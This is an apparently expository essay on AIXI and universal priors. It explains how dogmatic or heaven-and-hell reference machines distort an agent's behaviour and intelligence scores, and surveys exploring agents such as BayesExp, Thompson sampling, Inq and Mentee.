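The grue machine's user can't avoid seeing emerald N + 1, but the agent in the mines can tell the two hypotheses apart only by deviating. A single day in the west mine with any reward above zero would rule out the punishing world completely.

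A bystander with the same prior, watching someone else dig in the west mine, would give odds of ten to one that the miner will find nothing. When the miner finds stones, the bystander loses about 3.5 bits (log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46) more than someone with the ordinary prior, and from then on they make the same predictions. A user of V loses about 20 bits at the switch. The dogmatic prior is therefore less harmful to a predictor than the grue machine, but an agent that holds it misses out on 0.8 a day for ever.

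The opposite bias corrects itself, because a prior that makes an untried action look too good leads the agent to try it. If half the weight went to a world in which deviating from π gives a reward of 1 for ever, the agent would deviate at the first opportunity and soon find out whether this was true. A prior that makes deviating look too bad prevents the agent from testing it.

We can't just tell the agent to ignore threats it has never tested, because some are real. A robot that has never driven off a cliff has no experience of its own that doing so is bad, and it would be foolish to find out by trying. The agent in the east mine reasons from its prior as correctly as the robot does, so its mistake, if we call it one, is in the prior. Hutter had already considered a similar case in 2012. He guessed that AIXI would probably kill itself if its upbringing made it believe that it would go to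 heaven, meaning maximal reward for ever, and probably not if it expected hell. With a dogmatic prior, the belief comes from the reference machine instead of from the agent's upbringing.

### An agent that predicts a third of the bits

An agent can fail even at pure prediction when its predictions are actions. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that predicts each bit of a sequence and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A policy that is right about every third bit earns 1/3 on average. If π is this policy and ε is small enough, AIXI follows it and gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half of them right.

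For the emeralds, π could be to announce "green, blue, blue" over and over while every stone is green. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, once the agent knows the stones are green, following this pattern is worth about 0.333 and announcing "green" every time is worth at most 0.091, so the agent announces "blue" for two stones out of three. Over a million emeralds it makes about 667,000 wrong announcements, while a passive predictor makes at most 30 mistakes with U and 50 with the grue machine.

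The agent finds out the colour of every stone here, because its reward shows whether its announcement was right. It can learn that all emeralds are green and be nearly certain that the next one will be green. It still announces "blue", because its false belief is about what would happen to its rewards if it broke the pattern. The theorems about prediction limit errors in what the agent expects to see, but they do not limit the number of wrong announcements when an announcement is an action that can have further consequences.

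The example works only if the agent cares about more than the next reward. Leike and Hutter list similar failures in other standard tasks. In a bandit problem such as the two mines, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm with a positive average reward. In a task where the agent moves between states, the prior can keep AIXI repeating any loop with a positive average reward.

### Four or five bits

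Leike and Hutter limit how far these machines can be from an ordinary one by giving upper bounds on the length of the compiler prefixes in both directions. K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself.

| | Prefix that makes U behave like U′ | Prefix that makes U′ behave like U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + O(1) | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + O(1) | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

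For ε = 0.1, the last entry is 4 bits. The 2015 proof uses the weight ε/2, which strictly requires 5 bits, while Leike's later version uses ε, which requires 4. Either way, a prefix shorter than one character of text is enough to recover the ordinary machine from the dogmatic one.

In the passive setting, a compiler prefix of 5 bits would add at most 5 bits of log loss in total, even over an endless future. In the active setting, the same prefix can reduce an agent's reward from 1 a day to 0.2 a day for ever. Leike concludes that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. Such a theorem would have to use the length of the compiler prefix to limit the reward an agent loses by using another machine, but with the dogmatic prior, even a very short prefix allows a loss that never shrinks.

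The prefix in the other direction can be short too. It has to describe π and the number 0.1, but "always dig east" is about as simple as a policy can be, and 0.1 is also simple. The dogmatic machine can therefore pass the test of short compilers in both directions, just as grue machines can. Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind both priors should count as unnatural and could guide the search for natural ones. But they base this verdict on how agents behave with these machines, and the length of the prefixes would not have shown that the dogmatic machine is unnatural.

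*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a theory of learning among several agents, also uses the dogmatic prior to show that AIXI need not converge to optimal actions.

### A machine with exactly the same outputs

The prefix can even have length zero, at least for AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. Hutter designed AIXItl to choose among programs that have at most l bits and run for at most t steps per action. Each program outputs an action and a claimed lower bound on the reward it will earn. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length for ones showing that a program's claimed bound is never too high. At each step, it then takes the action of the verified program with the highest claimed bound.

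Leike constructs a machine U′ on which this search finds nothing. Let q be a program that derives one consequence after another from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and halts if it finds a contradiction. To compute step k, U′ first runs q for k steps. If q has halted by then, U′ outputs 2, which is an invalid value because no value can exceed 1. Otherwise U′ does what U does.

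If Peano arithmetic is consistent, q never halts, and U′ always gives the same output as U. But Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that q never halts. It can prove that if q halts, no program passes the test. A proof that some program passes would therefore also prove that q never halts, so there is no proof that any program passes. AIXItl's list of verified programs is therefore empty, and it cannot choose an action.

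AIXI itself acts the same on both machines, because both give it the same prior. The failure affects only an approximation that relies on proofs about the machine, and it depends on the machine's written description. Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated and prefers simpler approximations, which don't depend on a system of proofs.

### What AIXI still learns

With any universal prior, even a dogmatic one, AIXI learns to predict the results of its own course of action. If μ is the true environment and the agent follows the policy π, then

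V_ξ^π(h) − V_μ^π(h) → 0

with probability one as the history h grows. The value that the agent expects from its policy approaches the value that the policy really has. This is called on-policy convergence.

The argument resembles the one for predictors. Once the policy π is fixed, the mixture assigns every possible history at least a constant fraction of the probability that μ assigns it, which is the dominance property extended to actions. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then implies that the agent's probabilities for the whole future approach the true ones as long as it keeps following π. If two sets of probabilities for the future differ by at most d, the values computed from them also differ by at most d, because a value is an average of numbers between 0 and 1.

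Leike stresses that this does not make the policy a good one. The theorem compares the expected and the true value of the policy that the agent follows, but it doesn't compare that policy with any other. In the mines, with ε = 0.1, the result is:

| Policy | Value the agent expects | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Dig in the east mine every day | approaches 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Switch to the west mine | at most 0.091 | 1 |

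The first row keeps getting more accurate, but the second stays wrong because the agent never acts on it and so never observes anything that contradicts it. If the agent checked its past predictions against what happened, it would find them excellent.

An ordinary machine doesn't remove this danger entirely. Leike reports a theorem by Laurent Orseau that holds for every universal prior. In some computable environment, AIXI eventually decides that its current policy is good enough and stops trying alternatives. If the environment later changes so that one of these alternatives would give more reward, the agent doesn't notice, and in Orseau's example the value of its policy stays one half below the best possible value for ever. The choice of machine affects which environments cause this, and a dogmatic machine can make it happen even in tasks as simple as choosing between two mines.

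## What follows for measures of intelligence, and which repairs work

With a dogmatic prior, AIXI digs in the poorer mine forever, and most people would call that unintelligent. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to measure intelligence numerically. According to Leike, they collected definitions of intelligence from many academic fields and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The numerical measure has to weight each environment, and Legg and Hutter used a universal prior to set the weights.

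### The Legg–Hutter score

The score of a policy π on the reference machine U is

Υ_U(π) = Σ w_ν · V_ν^π,

where the sum runs over all computable environments ν, V_ν^π is the value of π in ν from the first step onwards, and w_ν is the weight of ν in the universal prior of U. This weighted average is the value of π in the mixture ξ. Since AIXI is a policy with the highest value in ξ, it has the highest possible score on the machine that supplies its prior.

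Every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because some computable environments give a reward of 1 at every step whatever the agent does, and others always give 0. An agent that minimizes its expected reward gets the lowest score. Achieving that score is as hard as achieving AIXI's, which is the highest, since replacing every reward r by 1 − r turns one task into the other. No computable policy achieves either score exactly, but a table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps comes close to the highest when k is large, because discounting gives later rewards little weight.

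Suppose a compiler prefix of c bits makes another machine U′ behave like U. Then every environment has at least 2^-c times as much weight on U′ as on U, and so

Υ_U′(π) ≥ 2^-c · Υ_U(π).

The same constant factor adds at most c bits to a predictor's log loss, which is negligible over a long record. But an intelligence score is a single number below 1, with no long record over which the factor's effect could become negligible. If c is 10, the factor is about 1,000, so a policy that scores 0.9 on U is guaranteed a score of only about 0.0009 on U′.

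### Heaven and hell

Scores can really differ this much. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes an environment ν in which the first action decides everything: α leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 for ever, and β leads to hell, with a reward of 0 for ever. Now define the prior

ξ′ = 0.999 · ν + 0.001 · ξ.

The mixture of ν and ξ is universal because it gives every environment at least a thousandth of the weight that ξ does, which corresponds to a prefix of ten bits. A policy that begins with α gets 0.999 from ν and a little more from ξ, so it scores above 0.999. A policy that begins with β gets nothing from ν and less than 0.001 from ξ. No deterministic policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999. Leike adds that randomized policies can fill the gap, and tossing a fair coin to choose between α and β gives a score of about one half.

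We can build a second machine in the same way but let β lead to heaven and α to hell. If we build an AIXI on each machine and score both agents on both machines, we get:

| | Score on the α-heaven machine | Score on the β-heaven machine |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI built on the α-heaven machine | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |
| AIXI built on the β-heaven machine | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |

Leike and Hutter prove this kind of reversal in general. For any AIXI agent, one can find its first action and build a machine on which that action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. On that machine, the agent's score is as close to 0 as we like, while other policies score close to 1.

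One can also keep the scoring machine U fixed and change the machine on which AIXI is built. Some computable policy scores very close to the minimum on U. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI imitates this policy almost perfectly, so it also scores close to the minimum.

Conversely, any computable policy, even "do nothing", comes within any chosen distance of the highest score on some machine. Leike and Hutter derive this too from the dogmatic prior, because a policy that AIXI imitates scores almost as well as AIXI. The highest score on such a machine may be low. But a variant of heaven and hell makes "do nothing" score above 0.999 by giving a weight of 0.999 to a world where the reward is 1 as long as the agent does nothing and 0 forever after it does anything else.

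In a 2005 book, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike thinks the results about bad priors seriously challenge this claim, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence unless someone finds new arguments for its optimality. A high intelligence score means that a policy does well in the kinds of environment that the chosen universal machine makes probable. People who agree on a machine can still use the score to compare agents, just as they can compare the complexity of strings.

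### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Economists call an arrangement Pareto optimal if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. For agents, environments take the place of people. A policy π is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This standard does not weight the environments, so it does not depend on the choice of universal machine. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets it.

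Leike and Hutter showed that every other policy meets it too. Suppose that some policy π did not. Then there would be a rival that is never worse than π in any computable environment and is better in at least one. The two policies must choose different actions after some history that both can reach. Let h be the first such history, and build an environment that works as follows:

- It produces the percepts in h, whatever the agent does.
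- At the next step, it checks the agent's action. If this is the action that π takes after h, the reward is 1 from then on.
- If it is any other action, the reward is 0 from then on.

In this environment π does better than the rival, which contradicts the assumption that the rival is never worse. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program stores only one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call it a "buddy environment" of π.

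In the mines, digging west every day is better than digging east every day if the west mine gives a reward of 1 and the east mine gives 0.2. But in another computable world, called a buddy environment, anyone who digs east on the first day gets 1 forever and everyone else gets nothing. So neither policy is at least as good as the other in every world. The buddy environment needs only finitely many internal states, so considering only environments this simple does not help. Leike later extended the proof to policies that choose actions at random.

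Ranking policies requires deciding how much each environment matters. Hutter's balanced version of Pareto optimality does this with the weights w_ν, but a policy is then optimal exactly when it has the highest Legg–Hutter score, so optimality again depends on the choice of universal machine.

### A horizon of one step

Under the dogmatic prior, the agent expects endless punishment if it deviates from a particular policy, so one possible repair is to make the agent maximize only its next reward. Leike and Hutter report that AIXI predicts sequences successfully with a constant horizon of one step, because the threat of endless punishment can't deter an agent that ignores later rewards.

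The agent that kept announcing "green, blue, blue", though it knew all emeralds were green, would behave differently with a horizon of one step. Announcing "blue" would be worth almost nothing, because the agent is nearly certain that the next stone is green. Announcing "green" would be worth about 0.09, because the punishing world might not be real. The agent would therefore announce "green", and receiving the reward would refute the punishing world.

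An agent that considers only the next day's reward would stay in the east mine, where it expects 0.2, compared with at most 0.091 in the west. Even with a sensible prior, it would often stay there because it ignores the rewards that a discovery could bring on later days. A short horizon works for prediction because the agent sees the right answer whatever it predicts, so it never has to give up reward to learn.

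### Worlds without final mistakes

Another repair limits the environments to ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The process is ergodic if the agent can get from every state to every other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that such an environment contains no real danger, because an agent can recover from every mistake.

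Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally here, whatever positive weights it starts with. Let V\*_μ(h) be the highest value that any policy can achieve in the true environment μ after the history h. Then

V\*_μ(h) − V_μ^π(h) → 0

with probability one as h grows. The proof requires that the agent's prior cover only ergodic processes with finitely many states, and that its effective horizon grow without limit. The effective horizon is the number of steps that account for all but a small share ε of the remaining discount weight. With γ_t = 0.99^t and ε = 0.01, it is always 459 steps. With γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t, it is about 940 steps after 10,000 steps and about 9,200 after a million.

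In an ergodic process with finitely many states, an agent needs only a fixed number of steps to explore everything to a given level of confidence, whatever has happened before. If its horizon keeps growing, it loses a smaller and smaller share of the value by exploring, so an agent that starts from scratch late in its life loses almost nothing. The Bayesian agent does at least as well as such an agent by its own estimate, and its true value provably approaches the optimum too.

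Leike notes that if the horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent again, even though all its hypotheses are ergodic. An endless hell is not ergodic, but a thousand days without reward followed by a return to normal can be. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after those thousand days contributes less than 0.005 per cent of the value, so the agent avoids the temporary hell about as strongly as an endless one.

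This theorem does not help AIXI, whatever its horizon, because AIXI's prior covers all computable environments, including those with an endless hell. The repair works by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake.

### Agents that keep exploring

If we want to keep all computable environments, we can change the agent instead. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap between V\* and the value of its own policy tends to zero in every environment of the class. Bayesian agents like AIXI are not asymptotically optimal, since they can stop exploring too early. An asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, each time for a whole effective horizon, because a good reward may come only after a long series of actions.

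Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp normally maximises expected reward, as AIXI does. It also calculates how much it expects to learn by exploring, measured by the average change in its probabilities. Whenever this gain exceeds a threshold ε_t, which falls over time, BayesExp spends an effective horizon on the actions it expects to learn the most from. In the mines with ε = 0.1, the agent gives the punishing world a probability of 0.909, so a day in the west would yield about 0.44 bits of information. BayesExp goes there once its threshold drops below that. Cohen and colleagues explain that if the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, so exploration becomes rarer over time.

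Thompson sampling, which William Thompson introduced in 1933 for bandit problems, explores by making random choices. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that picks one environment at random according to the probabilities it currently assigns, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then picks again. The true environment keeps a positive probability, so the agent continues to draw it. If the agent draws an environment in which it wrongly expects high rewards, it tests that expectation by following the policy.

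*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, which decides at random whether to explore and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Lattimore and Hutter had proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal, but their proof does not cover policies that make random choices.

| Agent | Environments | Discounting | What tends to zero |
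|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agent with a restricted prior | ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states | effective horizon grows without limit | the gap itself, with probability one |
| BayesExp | all computable environments | effective horizon never shrinks, and H_t(ε_t)/ε_t grows more slowly than t | the average gap over all steps so far, with probability one |
| Thompson sampling | any countable class that contains the true environment | no extra condition | the expected gap at step t |
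| Inq | all computable environments | bounded effective horizon | the gap itself, with probability one |

H_t(ε_t) is the effective horizon at step t for the share ε_t. If the horizon grows more slowly than t for every fixed share, some choice of thresholds satisfies the condition for BayesExp.

BayesExp and Thompson sampling may both make infinitely many bad decisions. BayesExp's must take up a vanishing share of the time, while for Thompson sampling the probability of a bad decision at step t must tend to zero. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Thompson sampling keeps starting a worthless detour and finishes it each time, although turning back halfway would be better. The gap between its value and the optimal value repeatedly rises to at least (γ − γ²)/2, so the gap does not tend to zero with probability one. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the gap's average over time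 does. Cohen and colleagues later list Thompson sampling as optimal in this average sense, but the 2016 proof by Leike and colleagues covers only the expected gap.

None of these guarantees depends on the size of the initial weights, so the dogmatic prior can delay these agents but can't keep them in the east mine forever. Suppose a Thompson sampler considers only the punishing world, with probability 0.909, and an ordinary world in which the west mine gives a reward of 1. If it follows each draw for 459 days, it spends on average ten such periods, or about twelve and a half years, in the east before it first digs west. If the ordinary world has a probability of only 2^-20, the average wait is about 1.3 million years. A predictor with the same prior would incur about 20 bits of log loss. The Thompson sampler's waiting time doubles with every additional bit, and Leike and colleagues give no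 general rate of convergence that would exclude such delays.

### The price of trying everything

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy from its current position. If the agent is in a trap it cannot escape, every action is equally useless, so any action is optimal. Leike concludes that in environments with traps, an agent either gets caught in one or is not asymptotically optimal, because an asymptotically optimal agent has to check whether a trap contains a hidden reward.

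Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result, assuming that the true environment offers no heaven, meaning that the agent's value does not approach 1. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, like Inq, then with probability one any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible, roughly, when the agent will never again have a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. For agents that are optimal only on average over time, the event either happens or such opportunities stop occurring regularly. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer bring about its own destruction "incapacitated", since a capable agent in the real world normally could.

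The proof reverses the reasoning behind the dogmatic prior. Suppose an agent stops trying some course of action after a hundred attempts, although it keeps having the opportunity. Some computable environment behaves like the true one until the hundred-and-first attempt and then gives the maximum reward for ever. An agent that must learn to act optimally in every computable environment can't ignore this possibility, however improbable its prior makes it, so it keeps trying the action. If each attempt has at least a one per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is at most about 0.00004, and its chance of surviving for ever is zero.

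One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

AIXI may also leave such questions unanswered. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other has a prior probability of one half of giving 0 forever; otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, a later attempt is worth at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. The agent therefore stops exploring, which Cohen and colleagues think is reasonable given the danger of trying everything. However, it then relies on its prior for whatever it has not tried,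 so a bad machine can mislead it again.

Regret is a stricter standard, because it compares the agent's total reward with what the best policy would have received from the beginning. In general, no agent can keep its regret small. If α leads to heaven and β to hell in one world, and the reverse in another, any definite first choice loses one unit of reward per step forever in one of the two worlds. Leike and colleagues therefore assume recoverability, which means that an agent that switches to the best policy late can still recover most of the value, and that the loss from earlier mistakes shrinks to zero over time. If the discount weights are also positive and decreasing, and the horizon grows more slowly than time, the average regret per step of a Thompson sampler tends to zero. Recoverability is a very strong assumption under ordinary geometric discounting, because the horizon stays constant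 and recovery has to become ever faster.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different compromise, an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the action. If its effective horizon is bounded and its priors include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero. This holds for any positive prior weights. But if the mentor always digs in the east mine, Mentee can satisfy the guarantee by doing the same. Mentee's safety also depends on the mentor avoiding dangerous actions, so someone has to know enough about the world to choose such a mentor.

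### Restricting the allowed machines

A repair that leaves AIXI unchanged would have to exclude the bad machines. Requiring a short compiler would not exclude them, because a prefix of only four or five bits is enough to recover the ordinary machine from the dogmatic one, and ten bits are enough for the heaven-and-hell machine.

Leike and Hutter mention that Legg and Joel Veness chose a symmetric prior so that an agent acting at random scores exactly one half. We can make a prior symmetric by giving each environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which every reward r becomes 1 − r. This counters the original dogmatic prior, because the mirror image of a world that punishes the agent for leaving the east mine rewards it for leaving. If both worlds fit the observations equally well, leaving is worth at least 0.45.

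However, a slightly different threat passes the test. In this version, the world behaves like a symmetric mixture ξ as long as the agent digs in the east. If the agent leaves, it gets 0 forever if its average reward so far was below one half, and 1 forever if it was above one half. Exchanging r and 1 − r does not change this rule, so the world is its own mirror image, and a symmetric prior can give it a probability of 0.909. Since the east mine gives a reward of only 0.2, the agent again expects at most 0.091 from leaving, so it stays.

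Background knowledge does not remove the threat either. Even films of a thousand other miners growing rich in the west would not be evidence against the hypothesis that the world punishes only this agent for leaving.

Excluding every machine on which AIXI behaves badly would require a prior assumption about the environment, because which behaviour is bad depends on the environment. If leaving the east mine really led to ruin, the dogmatic machine would be an excellent choice. Excluding that machine therefore assumes that leaving the mine does not lead to ruin, which is reasonable but does not follow from measuring simplicity.

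### Universal agents in 2025 and 2026

The two 2026 proposals for handling the prior are Ebtekar and colleagues' plain machine with an oracle and Young's averages over machines. Both come with guarantees about prediction, but a bound on log loss does not bound how much an agent loses by avoiding an action.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter co-wrote, changes what the prior covers. AIXI treats its own policy as outside the world, whereas the paper's agents are part of the world and predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Their hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent and possibly others like it, and simpler universes get more weight. Two agents that try to predict each other can end up in an endless regress. The paper avoids this with reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs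 that use the same oracle.

The central condition is that the prior contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the true universe a positive probability. The agents' predictions then converge to the true probabilities. The size of that positive probability doesn't matter in the long run, so changing the machine doesn't prevent convergence. The result about behaviour is weaker. The agents approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can apparently stay wrong about actions that nobody takes, so two miners who both stay in the east because they fear the west could be in such an equilibrium.

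When an agent also predicts its own actions, the choice of universal machine can affect its decisions in a new way. The paper measures how similar two agents are by how well their programs can be compressed together, and an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If an unrelated opponent cooperates half the time, the agent should cooperate when the probability that it faces an exact copy of itself is above about 43 per cent. A difference of ten bits in program length changes the odds of facing a copy by a factor of about a thousand, which can easily move the probability across this threshold. If the game is played only once, the agent cannot use later observations to correct its choice.
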